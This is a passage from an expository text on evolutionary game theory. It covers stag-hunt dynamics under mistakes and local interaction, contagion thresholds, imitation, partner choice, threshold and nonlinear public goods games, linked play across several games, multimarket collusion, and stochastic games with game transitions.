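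The prediction also depends on how likely each type of player is to make a mistake. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer 2010) lists this among the main criticisms of the model and attributes it to James Bergin and Barton Lipman. If hare hunters err with probability ε but stag hunters only with probability ε³, leaving the stag-hunting outcome takes three mistakes, with a joint probability of order ε⁹. Leaving the hare-hunting outcome takes eight mistakes, with a joint probability of order ε⁸, so the population now hunts stag most of the time.

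It is hard to see why stag hunters would be so much more careful, though. A player who abandons a group of stag hunters loses only 0.25, while one who abandons a group of hare hunters loses 0.75. If people make mistakes more often when they have less to lose, they will abandon stag hunting more often than hare hunting, which strengthens the original result.

### Mistakes on a ring

Ellison addressed the problem of time by letting players interact with only a few neighbours. Suppose 100 players on a ring each play only with the players to their left and right, and choose the best response to what those two did in the last round. With a = 0.75, hunting stag is the best response only if both neighbours hunted stag.

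If two adjacent stag hunters switch to hunting hares by mistake, each now has a hare-hunting neighbour, so both stay with hares. The players on either side of the pair also have one hare-hunting neighbour each, so they switch in the next round, and their outer neighbours switch in the round after. The group grows by two players per round and covers the ring in 49 rounds. If players err 1 per cent of the time, some adjacent pair makes this mistake about once in 100 rounds. The ring therefore switches to hare hunting within a few hundred rounds, compared with 10²⁷ rounds for the well-mixed population.

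Returning to stag hunting is much harder on the ring than in the well-mixed population. The stag hunters at the two ends of any group each have a hare-hunting neighbour and switch to hare, so the group shrinks until it disappears. Stag hunting could return only if almost everyone on the ring erred at once.

As Weidenholzer points out, the time this takes does not increase with the number of players. A longer ring has more places where a pair can err, and each group of hare hunters only has to grow until it meets the next. The same argument works for stag hunting if a is below 1/2, so the risk-dominant action spreads on the ring, whichever it is. Local interaction makes the long-run prediction relevant, but the prediction is still hare hunting when a is above 1/2, even though everyone would do better hunting stag.

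Montanari and Saberi, in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, found that convergence is fast on poorly connected networks, such as low-dimensional lattices, and slow on well-connected ones, such as random graphs. On a well-connected network, the neighbours of a small group also have many links to the rest of the population, which make them less likely to adopt the group's strategy.

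### How far an action can spread

Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, worked out when an action can spread from a few players to everyone without further mistakes. In his model, the population is infinite, each player has a limited number of neighbours, and players adopt the new action if at least a share q of their neighbours use it. In the stag hunt, q is a for stag hunting and 1 − a for hare hunting. The contagion threshold of a network is the largest q at which an action can spread from some finite group to everyone.

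| Network | Contagion threshold | Stag hunting can spread if a is below | Hare hunting can spread if a is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, two neighbours each | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Square lattice, four neighbours | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Square lattice with diagonals, eight neighbours | 3/8 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Row of villages of nine, with one link per player to each adjacent village | 1/10 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

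The threshold is never above 1/2, so an action that is not risk-dominant cannot spread in this way on any network. The line is the most favourable case for spreading, so results for it can mislead. On the square lattice, neither action can take over from a small group when a is between 0.25 and 0.75, and stag hunters and hare hunters can live next to each other indefinitely. If a straight border separates them, every player on the border has three neighbours of the same kind and one of the other, so at a = 0.6, for example, no player gains by switching.

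An action stops spreading when it reaches a group whose members interact mostly with each other. Morris calls a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of their neighbours inside it. If each member has more than 1 − q of their neighbours inside, fewer than q are outside, and the action can never enter. In the table's villages, each person has eight neighbours at home and one in each adjacent village, so when a whole adjacent village has switched, only one in ten of a villager's neighbours has adopted the action. A hierarchy in which each person has one superior and three subordinates also has a low threshold, 1/4, because everyone below a given person forms a cohesive group.

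Having more neighbours does not in itself prevent contagion. If players on the square lattice interact with everyone up to two steps away, counting diagonal moves, the threshold rises to 5/12, and it approaches 1/2 as the interaction distance increases. Morris shows that a threshold close to 1/2 requires the number of players within n steps to grow more slowly than exponentially, which happens when neighbours' neighbours are often neighbours themselves. It also requires that players far from where the action started all have roughly the same share of their neighbours on the side from which it is coming.

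### Imitation instead of best response

A best-responding player chooses the strategy with the highest payoff against its current neighbours, while an imitator copies whoever seems to be doing well. Imitation can favour stag hunting. For instance, under weak selection and death-birth updating with four neighbours, stag hunting had the advantage up to a = 0.625, beyond the point where it stops being risk-dominant.

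To see why, consider a larger ring in which each player interacts with the two nearest players on either side and a hare is worth 0.7. Start with four stag hunters in a row among hare hunters. The two outer ones have two stag hunters among their four neighbours and average 0.5, while the two inner ones have three and average 0.75. If players copy the most successful person they can see, a hare hunter next to the group switches, because it can see one of the inner stag hunters, who earns more than any hare hunter. The group grows by one at each end in every round until all hunt stag. Under best response the same group would collapse, because its outer members would do better hunting hares.

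The best-responding player considers what a lone stag hunter would earn at the border, which is too little to encourage hunting stag. The imitator sees the earnings of someone further inside the group and ignores that this person has better neighbours. Weidenholzer's survey reports several models in which imitation among neighbours leads to the payoff-dominant outcome, and similarly explains that imitators don't try to minimise risk.

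Imitation alone isn't enough to produce stag hunting, however. Players in the model of Mailath and colleagues also imitate, by moving towards the action with the higher average payoff, and they end up hunting hare. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo changed one assumption, so that each player meets only one random partner per round before the payoffs are compared. Miękisz outlines their proof that stag hunting is then stochastically stable if the population is large enough.

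With ten players and a = 0.75, two mistakes can move the population from hare hunting to stag hunting. If two hare hunters switch to stag by mistake, they have a one in nine chance of meeting each other. If they do, stag hunters average 1 that round and hare hunters 0.75, so the others switch to stag too. When everyone hunts stag, a single switch to hare leaves one of the nine remaining stag hunters without a catch, but their average is still 0.89. Two switches can lower it to exactly 0.75, which gives nobody a reason to change. It takes three to push it lower, so the population leaves hare hunting more easily than stag hunting.

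This result depends on the size of the population, and the prediction can change from hare to stag and back to hare as the population grows. With only four players, one hare hunter reduces the stag hunters' average to 0.67, so a single mistake can end stag hunting, and hare hunting lasts. Miękisz also shows that if the rate of mistakes stays fixed, however low, and players revise their actions one at a time, a sufficiently large population hunts hare again. A thousand accidental stag hunters among a hundred thousand players will not all happen to meet each other, so their average payoff stays close to 0.01.

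Chance in who meets whom can also favour hare hunting. In *Altruistic behavior pays, or the importance of fluctuations in evolutionary game theory*, Sánchez, Cuesta and Roca simulated a stag hunt in which stag hunting should win whenever more than half the players start as stag hunters. A player's probability of reproducing was proportional to the payoff it had collected since the last replacement. When only one game took place between replacements, all 1,000 players became hare hunters from every starting share tried. After a single game, only its two players have any payoff, and if one hunted stag and the other hare, only the hare hunter can reproduce.

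When competitors always play each other, with four partners and a = 0.75, the handicap that Hauert and Miękisz calculated is so large that stag hunting can't succeed from any mixed starting point. Whether imitation leads to good outcomes therefore depends on who copies whom, and after how many games.

### Choosing whom to meet

Hunting stag is risky because the partner may be a hare hunter. Players who can choose their partners can reduce this risk without persuading anyone to change strategy. *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation*, by Skyrms and Pemantle, analyses a population in which every player visits one other player in each round. The chance of visiting a particular player is proportional to the visitor's weight for that player, which starts at 1. After a visit, each of the two adds their payoff from the game to their weight for the other. A hare is worth 0.75 in this model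 too.

A stag hunter who meets a hare hunter gets nothing, so the weight for that hare hunter stays at 1. Every meeting with another stag hunter adds 1 to the weight for that stag hunter. With five stag hunters and five hare hunters, a stag hunter's first visit goes to another stag hunter with probability 4/9, or 44 per cent. After ten successful meetings, the probability is 14/19, or 74 per cent. Skyrms and Pemantle proved that this probability approaches 1 in the long run.

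They also proved that hare hunters end up visiting only hare hunters, which is less obvious, because a hare hunter gets 0.75 from any meeting. This happens because stag hunters gradually stop visiting hare hunters, while hare hunters keep visiting each other and each visit strengthens the tie between the two. Once the two groups have separated, stag hunters earn 1 and hare hunters earn 0.75, so anyone who compares the groups has a reason to hunt stag.

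Whether the whole population ends up hunting stag depends on how quickly players change their behaviour compared with how quickly they change partners. Skyrms and Pemantle ran simulations of 1,000 rounds in which players occasionally switched to the type that had done best in the previous round. When the probability of switching was 0.1, everyone ended up hunting stag in 22 per cent of the runs and hare in the other 78 per cent. When it was 0.01, stag hunting took over in 71 per cent. Slower switching gives stag hunters time to find one another before they change to hunting hare.

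Slow learning about partners has the opposite effect. When the weights started at 1,000 instead of 1, ten good meetings barely changed whom a player visited, and fewer than 1 per cent of the runs ended with everyone hunting stag.

The theorem relies on the generous assumptions that players remember every past meeting equally well and that a popular player can receive any number of visits in a round. If memories of old meetings fade, some hare hunters can get locked into visiting a single stag hunter, although Skyrms and Pemantle's simulations with ten players almost never ended that way. The theorem also assumes that a visit from a hare hunter takes none of a stag hunter's time, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

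Other models of partner choice that Weidenholzer surveys give mixed results. When players can move between locations, they tend to leave places where people hunt hare for places where people hunt stag. If some players can't move, both conventions may survive. When players pay for each link they keep, low costs lead to the risk-dominant outcome, while high costs favour the payoff-dominant outcome in some models but allow either outcome in another.

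### Public goods that need enough contributors

Public goods games can also have two stable outcomes. In the linear version, the loss or gain from contributing does not depend on what the others do. It does depend on them if the good needs a minimum number of contributors, as with a bridge that is useless until it is finished. Pacheco and colleagues analysed such a game, the N-person stag hunt, in 2009.

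In the first case, groups of five play with r = 4, and contributions are lost unless all five players contribute. Each contributor gives up 1, and receives 4 if the other four also contribute and nothing otherwise. In a well-mixed population where a share x contributes, the other four all contribute with probability x⁴, so contributing gives the higher expected payoff if 4x⁴ is greater than 1. The critical share is about 71 per cent. Above it the population moves towards full cooperation, and below it towards none, as in the two-player stag hunt.

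If three contributors are enough, the game is more complicated:

| Other contributors | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for holding back | Gain from contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.4 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | −0.2 |

A player gains by contributing only if exactly two others contribute. If fewer do, the group fails anyway, and if more do, it succeeds without the player's contribution. The chance of having exactly two contributing partners is 6x²(1 − x)², where x is the share of contributors in the population. Averaged over all possible groups, contributing gives a higher payoff than not contributing when x is between about 41 and 82 per cent.

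Contributors disappear if they start at less than 41 per cent of the population. If they start above that share, they settle at 82 per cent, where most groups reach the minimum and some players take advantage of the others. The game therefore resembles a stag hunt when contributors are rare and a snowdrift game when they are common.

A lower minimum doesn't always make cooperation easier. If r falls to 3, the critical share when all five must contribute rises to 76 per cent, and full cooperation is still stable. When three are enough, contributing no longer gives a higher average payoff than withholding at any x, and cooperation always dies out. The stricter rule makes every contribution necessary, so no member gains by withholding when the others all contribute.

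### Returns that accelerate in some groups

A critical share can also arise without a fixed minimum, if each contribution adds more than the one before. Suppose r = 3 in groups of five and each contribution is worth 1.4 times the previous one. The first returns 0.6 to its contributor, the second 0.84 and the third 1.18, so from the third onwards contributors get back more than they put in. In a well-mixed population, cooperation takes over if more than 34 per cent of players cooperate at the start.

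Contributors may not know in advance whether their group will work well together. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games*, studied the case in which this is random. With probability p, a group has synergy and each contribution is worth 1 + δ times the previous one. Otherwise the group has discounting and each is worth 1 − δ times the previous one. In a large well-mixed population, contributing pays if

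(r/G)[p(1 + δx)^(G−1) + (1 − p)(1 − δx)^(G−1)] > 1

With r = 3, G = 5 and synergy in 60 per cent of groups, the result depends on δ. If δ is 0.2, the left side stays below 1 even when everyone contributes, so defection always wins. If δ is 0.4, there are two stable outcomes, and the critical share is about 67 per cent.

Raising δ adds more to the pool in groups with synergy than it removes in groups with discounting. With five contributors and δ = 0.4, synergy raises the value of the pool from 5 to 10.9 before multiplication by r, while discounting lowers it to 2.3. Cooperation can be stable even when discounting is more common than synergy. For r = 4, δ = 0.6 and synergy in only 40 per cent of groups, the critical share is about 48 per cent.

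When r is greater than G, the linear game has no dilemma, but discounting can create one. With r = 5.1, p = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, Zhu and colleagues find a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. At δ = 0.15, full cooperation is also stable, so the population can end in either full cooperation or a mixture.

They also compared the well-mixed population with a network on which each player has four neighbours and strategies spread by pairwise comparison. In the linear game, the network does not change the threshold. With random returns, it makes cooperation harder when synergy is rare and easier when synergy is common. For r = 4 and δ = 0.6, cooperation did better in the well-mixed population when 20 or 30 per cent of the groups had synergy, and better on the network when the share was higher. The calculation for the network uses pair approximation and assumes weak selection, but simulations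 with 10,000 players agreed well with it.

Increasing the group size can make cooperation harder or easier. For r = 5, p = 0.6 and δ = 0.4, the formula gives no critical share in groups of five, where cooperation spreads from any positive share. The critical share is about 34 per cent in groups of ten and 26 per cent in groups of twenty. Zhu and colleagues conclude that synergy makes cooperation possible in large groups, after an intermediate range in which it is hardest. But this requires each contribution to add more than the one before, however large the group. In a group of twenty with synergy, the last contribution would be worth about 600 times as much as the first, and few real public goods can have returns like that.

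## Calculations for players who take part in several games at once

The calculations so far treat each game as if its players did nothing else. When the same people play two games at once, this is justified only if the second game does not change what happens in the first. Two games can look unrelated because their payoffs simply add up, yet still affect each other through imitation. Someone who imitates a successful player copies that player's behaviour in both games, even if only one game made that player successful.

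### Four types of player in two games

Suppose that a large well-mixed population plays the snowdrift game and the donation game from the first table, with b = 1.5 and c = 0.5 in the donation game. Each player has one strategy for each game, which gives four types. Let x₁₁ be the share of players who cooperate in both games, x₁₂ the share who cooperate only in the snowdrift game, x₂₁ the share who cooperate only in the donation game, and x₂₂ the share who defect in both. The replicator equation now applies to types:

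dxᵢⱼ/dt = xᵢⱼ(uᵢ + vⱼ − m)

Here uᵢ is the average payoff of strategy i in the first game, vⱼ is the average payoff of strategy j in the second, and m is the population's average total payoff.

In both populations below, half the players cooperate in each game. Cooperators and defectors then both get a payoff of 0.75 in the snowdrift game, while in the donation game cooperators get 0.25 and defectors get 0.75.

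| Snowdrift game | Donation game | Total payoff | Share, independent strategies | Share, linked strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 1.0 | 25% | 40% |
| Cooperate | Defect | 1.5 | 25% | 10% |
| Defect | Cooperate | 1.0 | 25% | 10% |
| Defect | Defect | 1.5 | 25% | 40% |

In the independent population, snowdrift cooperators and snowdrift defectors both earn 1.25 on average, so the share of snowdrift cooperators stays at one half, as it would if the snowdrift game were the only one. In the linked population, most snowdrift cooperators also cooperate in the donation game, which lowers their total payoff. Snowdrift cooperators earn 1.10 on average and snowdrift defectors earn 1.40, so cooperation in the snowdrift game declines, even though cooperators earn no less than defectors in that game.

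If y is the share who cooperate in the first game, the general formula is

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(u₁ − u₂) + D(v₁ − v₂), with D = x₁₁x₂₂ − x₁₂x₂₁

The first term is the ordinary replicator equation for the first game. The second term gives the influence of the other game and is zero when D is zero. In the linked population, D is 0.15.

This influence is temporary here. Donation cooperators gradually die out, and once everyone defects in the donation game, that game no longer gives anyone an advantage. The share of snowdrift cooperators falls to about 35 per cent and then returns to one half. If the two mixed types were missing from the start, players could copy only full cooperators or full defectors, and cooperation would disappear from both games.

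### When the games can be separated

If D is zero, a player's strategy in one game gives no information about their strategy in the other, and each game develops exactly as it would alone. For example, if 60 per cent of players cooperate in the first game and 30 per cent in the second, D is zero only when 18 per cent cooperate in both games, 42 per cent only in the first, 12 per cent only in the second and 28 per cent in neither. Populations that meet this condition form the Wright manifold, named after the geneticist Sewall Wright.

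A population that starts on the Wright manifold, where strategies in different games are independent, stays there. Because payoffs from the games add up, the growth rates of x₁₁ and x₂₂ have the same sum as those of x₁₂ and x₂₁, so the ratio x₁₁x₂₂/(x₁₂x₂₁) never changes. This ratio is 1 for independent strategies and 16 for the linked population in the table. Boll, Cassel and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Geometric Embedding Approach to Multiple Games and Multiple Populations* that any number of games can be calculated separately when strategies are independent. For ten games with two strategies each, this means tracking ten shares of cooperators instead of 1,024 types of player.

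Two-player games with two strategies still behave largely as they would separately, even when strategies are linked across games. Cressman, Gaunersdorfer and Wen (2000) analysed this case in *Evolutionary and Dynamic stability in Symmetric Evolutionary Games with Two Independent Decisions*, and later papers cite it for the conclusion that each game ends as it would alone. Venkateswaran and Gokhale found the same from three starting points when they combined a two-player game with a three-player game, each with two strategies.

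That conclusion needs a qualification. When a game has two stable outcomes, linking it to another game can change which one the population reaches, even though the outcomes themselves stay the same. Suppose a stag hunt replaces the snowdrift game, a hare is worth 0.5, and 55 per cent of the population hunt stag. If the stag hunt were played alone, everyone would end up hunting stag. But suppose the population also plays the donation game, and 45 per cent hunt stag and cooperate, 10 per cent hunt stag and defect, 5 per cent hunt hare and cooperate, and 40 per cent hunt hare and defect. Stag hunters earn 0.55 from hunting and hare hunters 0.50, but with the donation game included, stag hunters average 0.89 and hare hunters 1.19. The share of stag hunters soon falls below one half, after which they earn less than hare hunters in both games, and everyone ends up hunting hare.

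Whether real populations are close to independence depends on how strategies spread. If people copied their behaviour in different games from different role models, this would break up links between strategies, much as recombination breaks up links between genes. Chance has the opposite effect. *Multigame Effect in Finite Populations Induces Strategy Linkage Between Two Games* examined populations of 500 to 2,000 players who took part in two snowdrift-like games, with equilibria at which 20 per cent used the rarer strategy in one game and 30 per cent did so in the other. Random fluctuations tended to link the two rarer strategies, often until nearly everyone in the smaller minority also belonged to the larger one. This tendency was clearest in small populations.

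### Games with three strategies

When a game has three strategies, the influence of another game may persist. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third. Depending on the payoffs, a population either settles at one third of each strategy or keeps cycling. If paper and rock players behave differently in a second game, the paper players' behavior in that game also spreads whenever paper replaces rock. Hashimoto (2006), in *Unpredictability induced by unfocused games in evolutionary game dynamics*, showed that a population may therefore fail to reach a game's equilibrium even if that equilibrium is an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no small group of players with a different strategy can invade when the game is played alone.

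A second game can prevent a population from settling at an even mixture in rock-paper-scissors, even when the payoffs favour that mixture. *Evolutionary Dynamics and Extensive Form Games*, Sandholm's review of a book by Ross Cressman, describes an example in which two players watch a coin toss and then play rock-paper-scissors. The coin doesn't affect the payoffs, but players can choose differently after heads and tails, so they have two copies of the same game. Both copies settle at the equilibrium if the choices after heads and tails are independent, but the population can move away from it if they are linked. The single game would return to equilibrium from any mixture of the three strategies.

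Venkateswaran and Gokhale combined a rock-paper-scissors game, in which each strategy settles at one third, with a four-player game that has three strategies and four stable mixtures. One of the three populations they followed ended at a different mixture in the four-player game than it would have reached playing that game alone. In this population, players' strategies in the two games were strongly linked at the start. Of the players who used the first strategy in rock-paper-scissors, 63 per cent also used the first strategy in the four-player game, compared with about 8 per cent of the other players. Without this link, the same starting shares in each game would have led to the same mixture as playing the four-player game alone. When the second game was instead a three-player game with two strategies, all three populations took different routes than they would have in the separate games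 but reached the same equilibria.

Venkateswaran and Gokhale also used their equation to model lionesses, which defend a territory and hunt together. Territorial defence is a linear public goods game for twelve lionesses with r = 3. Leaders contribute, laggards join the patrol without contributing, and loners stay out and get a fixed payoff of 1. When the lionesses play only this game, the three types rise and fall in endless cycles. The hunt is a public goods game for groups of twenty that needs at least ten contributors. When they play only the hunt, cooperation either dies out or settles at a stable share.

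Joining the games changed the outcome of both. From one starting point, the cycles continued in territorial defence and spread to hunting. From another, loners who defected in the hunt took over the population, although cooperators would have survived in the hunting game alone. From the third, the territorial cycle stopped with all three types present. Hunting behaviour would therefore be hard to explain by watching only the hunt, because a lioness's success in territorial defence also affects how her hunting behaviour spreads. However, the parameters are illustrative, and the model does not establish how lionesses came to divide these tasks.

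### Answering defection in another game

In all these models, players have a fixed action in each game, and only copying connects the games. When the same partners meet repeatedly, they can also connect the games deliberately, by defecting in one game in response to defection in another.

Economists studied this possibility in firms that compete in several markets. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out when such contact helps firms to collude, which is a form of cooperation at the expense of their customers. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, illustrates the argument with two firms that sell the same product. If both charge the monopoly price, they share the profit. A firm that undercuts the other takes the whole profit once, after which competition leaves both with nothing. Let δ be the value today of one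 unit of profit in the next period. Collusion lasts if

(1/2)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.5

In a second market, where the firms set prices only every other period, the condition is δ² ≥ 0.5, or δ ≥ 0.707. If δ is 0.65, the firms can collude in the first market but not in the second. Suppose they agree to end collusion in both markets if either firm cheats in one. A firm that cheats then does best to cheat in both at once, and if the two markets have the same total value over time, the combined condition is δ + δ² ≥ 1. This holds for any δ above 0.618, so the firms can now collude in both markets. The threat of losing collusion in the first market is stronger than is needed to prevent cheating there, so it can also help prevent cheating in the second.

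If the markets are identical, no market has surplus to move to another. Linking them doubles both the punishment and the profit from cheating everywhere at once, so δ must still be at least 0.5. Bernheim and Whinston called this the irrelevance result.

Donahue and colleagues asked whether players who learn by copying would discover linked strategies. In their main simulations, pairs played two donation games repeatedly. Cooperating cost a player 1 in each game and gave the partner 5 in the first game and 3 in the second. A strategy specified how likely a player was to cooperate, given what the partner had done in the previous round. Unlinked players could react only to the partner's action in the same game, while linked players could react to the partner's actions in both games.

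| | Cooperation in the first game (b = 5) | Cooperation in the second game (b = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlinked strategies | 74.1% | 37.5% |
| Linked strategies | 87.2% | 64.4% |

Linking increased cooperation mainly in the less valuable game, without reducing it in the more valuable one. Linked players typically responded to a defection in either game by cooperating less in both.

The condition for full cooperation shows what they gain. By defecting once, a player saves the cost of 1, so the partner's reaction must take away at least 1 in the next round. In separate games, the partner can forgive a defection at most 80 per cent of the time in the first game, which costs the defector 0.2 × 5 = 1, and at most 67 per cent of the time in the second. In linked games, only the total matters. After a defection in the second game, the partner can keep cooperating there and withhold cooperation in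 the first game 20 per cent of the time. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of cooperating in the two games after a single defection, the condition is

5(1 − p₁) + 3(1 − p₂) ≥ 1

After a defection in both games the right-hand side is 2.

Full cooperation was already an equilibrium in each game without linking, so the higher cooperation rates must come from how easily the population reaches it and how long it lasts. Many more strategies satisfy the linked condition, so random exploration is more likely to produce one. These strategies are also harder to displace: it took more than 18,000 randomly generated strategies to replace a linked strategy that sustained full cooperation, compared with about 1,000 for an unlinked one. This also explains why Donahue and colleagues found a benefit even for identical games, where the irrelevance result still holds.

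When players also remember their own last action, linking games can make full cooperation possible where a simple strategy would fail. Win-stay, lose-shift, a well-known strategy for a single repeated game, cooperates if both players chose the same action in the last round and defects otherwise. It is stable only if the benefit is at least twice the cost in every game. The linked version cooperates in all games if the two players' actions matched in each of them, and defects in all games otherwise. It requires only that the total benefit be at least twice the total cost. In two games with costs of 1 each and benefits of 4 and 1.5, win-stay, lose-shift fails in the second game, while the linked version can sustain cooperation in both.

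Linking does not help in several situations. It cannot deter anyone if the players meet only once. In coordination games, players may cooperate without any threat of retaliation, and Donahue and colleagues found that linking then slightly reduced cooperation, especially if cooperation was risk-dominant. Linking also does not give a player general control over the partner's payoff. *Properties of zero-determinant strategies in multichannel games* (2025) found that the games in each channel tightly restrict when strategies that force a fixed linear relation between the players' payoffs exist.

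Linking markets can also make misunderstandings more damaging. In another example from Thomas, demand in each market collapses with probability 1/4, and a firm cannot tell this from a secret price cut by its rival. Collusion ends in both markets after one period with probability 1/16 if the firms treat the markets separately, but 7/16 if a bad result in either market ends collusion in both. Less drastic strategies can do better, but Thomas found that linking still does not raise profits if both markets have too little uncertainty. A firm can then cheat in one market and rely on the other to do well, which makes the bad result look like an accident.

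In Donahue and colleagues' model, players also have the same partner in both games. But a colleague who defects on one project may not be involved in the other, so the two may have no second project in which to retaliate. Basak and Sengupta (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks*, therefore gave each game its own network, so players could have different partners in each.

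### What adding payoffs leaves out

Both the separation of two-strategy games and the irrelevance result depend on adding the payoffs from each game, which assumes that a gain in one game is worth the same however well the player does in the other. This is not always true, since a meal is worth less to a lioness who has already eaten, and a day spent patrolling may leave her too tired to hunt.

Suppose that each game pays either 1 or 0 and that success is the square root of the total. Two players who each earn 1 in only one game then have a combined success of 2, compared with 1.41 for a player who earns 1 in both games and a player who earns 0 in both. The mixed types therefore grow faster than they would if success were the sum of the payoffs, and the ratio x₁₁x₂₂/(x₁₂x₂₁), which would then stay constant, instead halves about every 1.2 units of time while these payoffs last. Strategies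 that start out independent will become linked, so the Wright manifold no longer guarantees that the games can be separated.

*On interdependent supergames* (Spagnolo, 1999) shows that, in repeated games, contact in several markets always helps firms to collude when additional profit is worth less to them the more they already have. Take two identical markets in which collusion pays a firm 1 per period and undercutting pays 2 once and nothing afterwards. Suppose again that the firm values its total profit at the square root. If the markets are separate, cheating in one raises this value from √2 to √3 for one period and lowers it to 1 afterwards, so collusion lasts if δ is at least 0.43. If cheating in either market ends collusion in both, the firm does best to cheat in both. This raises the value to 2 for one period and lowers it to 0 afterwards, so collusion lasts if δ is at least 0.29.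 Both thresholds would be 0.5 if the firm simply added up its profits. Linking the markets helps here because losing all profit reduces the value by more than twice as much as losing half.

Even when payoffs from different games add up, a model of a finite population has to specify how they affect reproduction. Venkateswaran and Gokhale compared two methods. The first adds the payoffs and converts the total into fitness. The second converts each game's payoff into fitness and then adds the results, which might suit an animal that raises a separate brood in each season. If each game has a baseline fitness of 1 and selection is weak, a payoff difference in one of two games has only about half as much effect under the second method, because the other game adds its own baseline to the total fitness.

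People may also carry a habit from one game into another for no strategic reason, and experimenters call this behavioural spillover. The models above do not include it, because a player's strategy can combine any behaviour in one game with any behaviour in the other.

### Solving the problem alone

Two games can also be alternatives, so that taking part in one removes the need for the other. For example, people can work together against climate change or move to a place where it affects them less. Someone who moves no longer needs the collective solution and does not contribute to it. *Hinderance of cooperation by individual solutions* (Takesue, 2025) models this choice by joining a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. Each player chooses a single action across both games: cooperating, defecting or solving the problem alone.

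Solving the problem is worth b. Two cooperators pay c each, a lone cooperator pays 2c, and a player who uses the individual solution pays an amount between c and 2c. With b = 1.9, c = 1 and an individual solution that costs 1.5, the payoffs are:

| Player's action | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner solves it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Defect | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
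| Solve it alone | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Without defectors, this is a stag hunt. Cooperation takes over if more than half the players start out cooperating, and otherwise everyone solves the problem alone. Defectors make full cooperation unstable because they can exploit a population of cooperators. As defectors spread, cooperators become rare. Once cooperators make up less than about 21 per cent of the population, solving the problem alone gives a higher payoff than defecting. In a well-mixed population, the only stable outcome is therefore that everyone solves the problem alone and gets a payoff of 0.4, although they would each get 0.9 if they all cooperated.

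On a lattice, cooperators can survive because the three types of player replace one another in a cycle. Defectors replace cooperators, players who solve the problem alone replace defectors, and clusters of cooperators replace those players. In Takesue's simulations with b = 1.9, at most 23 per cent of players cooperated across the tested values of the cost of the individual solution and the strength of selection.

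Takesue also varied the payoffs more freely and found cases in which everyone ended up cooperating. The individual solution limited the spread of defectors, and clusters of cooperators could then expand as they would in a stag hunt. Cooperation often failed to take over if players occasionally switched to a random action, even at a rate of one in 100 million updates. A single defector inside a cluster can spread through it and stop its growth, and players who solve the problem alone then replace the defectors. In the experiments that inspired the model, groups could also solve their problem together at a lower cost, but many participants paid for an individual solution.

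## Calculations for games that change as they are played

In the calculations so far, players' actions never changed the payoffs of later games. When they do, a player who defects may face lower payoffs afterwards. For example, overgrazing a pasture leaves less grass for later seasons.

Suppose that two players meet repeatedly and play one of two donation games in each round. Cooperating costs c = 1 in both. It gives the partner b₁ = 1.8 in the richer game and b₂ = 1.3 in the poorer one. If both players cooperate, they play the richer game next. If either defects, they play the poorer one. Two players who never change their actions then earn the following per round in the long run:

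| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b₁ − c = 0.8 | −c = −1 |
| Defect | b₂ = 1.3 | 0 |

If the richer game were permanent, a player with a cooperative partner would gain 1 per round by defecting. Here the gain is only 0.5, because a pair with a defector stays in the poorer game. In general, the gain falls from c to c − (b₁ − b₂). If the benefits differ by more than c, the long-run payoffs form a stag hunt, although each game by itself is a prisoner's dilemma. Against a defector, a player still loses 1 per round by cooperating.

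Game theorists call this a stochastic game, a term that also covers cases like this one, where chance plays no part in the transitions.

### Repeated play with the same partner

*Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues, 2018) studies players who meet for many rounds and react to the last one. They can use a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, cooperating only if both players chose the same action in the last round. Suppose two such players are cooperating in the richer game and one defects once. Both defect in the next round because their last actions differed. They then cooperate again, but in the poorer game, and return to the richer game after that.

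| Round | Payoff without the defection | Payoff of the player who defects once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.4 | 2.1 |

The defection loses 0.3. If the pair always played the richer game, the third-round payoff would be 0.8 and the same defection would gain 0.2. If they always played the poorer game, it would gain 0.7. Win-stay, lose-shift can therefore sustain cooperation when the pair moves between the two games, but not in either game alone. The general condition is 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c, compared with b ≥ 2c in a fixed game. The calculation assumes that players value later rounds as much as the current one.

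Hilbe and colleagues also simulated populations of 100 players who copied successful strategies. For some payoffs, nearly everyone came to cooperate in the stochastic game, although neither of its component games produced much cooperation on its own. This happened in both public goods games and two-player games. Defectors lose twice, because their partners cooperate less and the game gets worse. The effect was largest when b₁ was intermediate. When b₁ is high, players cooperate even without transitions, and when b₁ is low, even the double loss doesn't deter defection.

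The transition rule affects cooperation more than the time spent in the richer game does. The researchers tested all eight rules in which the number of cooperators alone determines the next game. Players spent more time in the richer game under six of the rules but cooperated under only two. In both of these, mutual cooperation leads to the richer game and mutual defection to the poorer one. The game that follows a one-sided defection makes no difference, because both players then defect and earn nothing in either game. In another set of simulations, with four players and five possible games, cooperation was most common when any defection led immediately to the worst game. It was least common when all five games were equally rich, because defection could not then lead to a worse game.

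### Game transitions on networks

Su and colleagues showed that game transitions can also help players who have no memory and never retaliate. Each player on their network always cooperates or always defects, and each pair of neighbours has its own current game. After every round, one death-birth update takes place and all pairs move to the game that their last actions determine. If mutual cooperation leads to the richer game and any defection to the poorer one, weak selection favours cooperation when

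b₁/c > k − ((k − 1)/2) × (b₁ − b₂)/c

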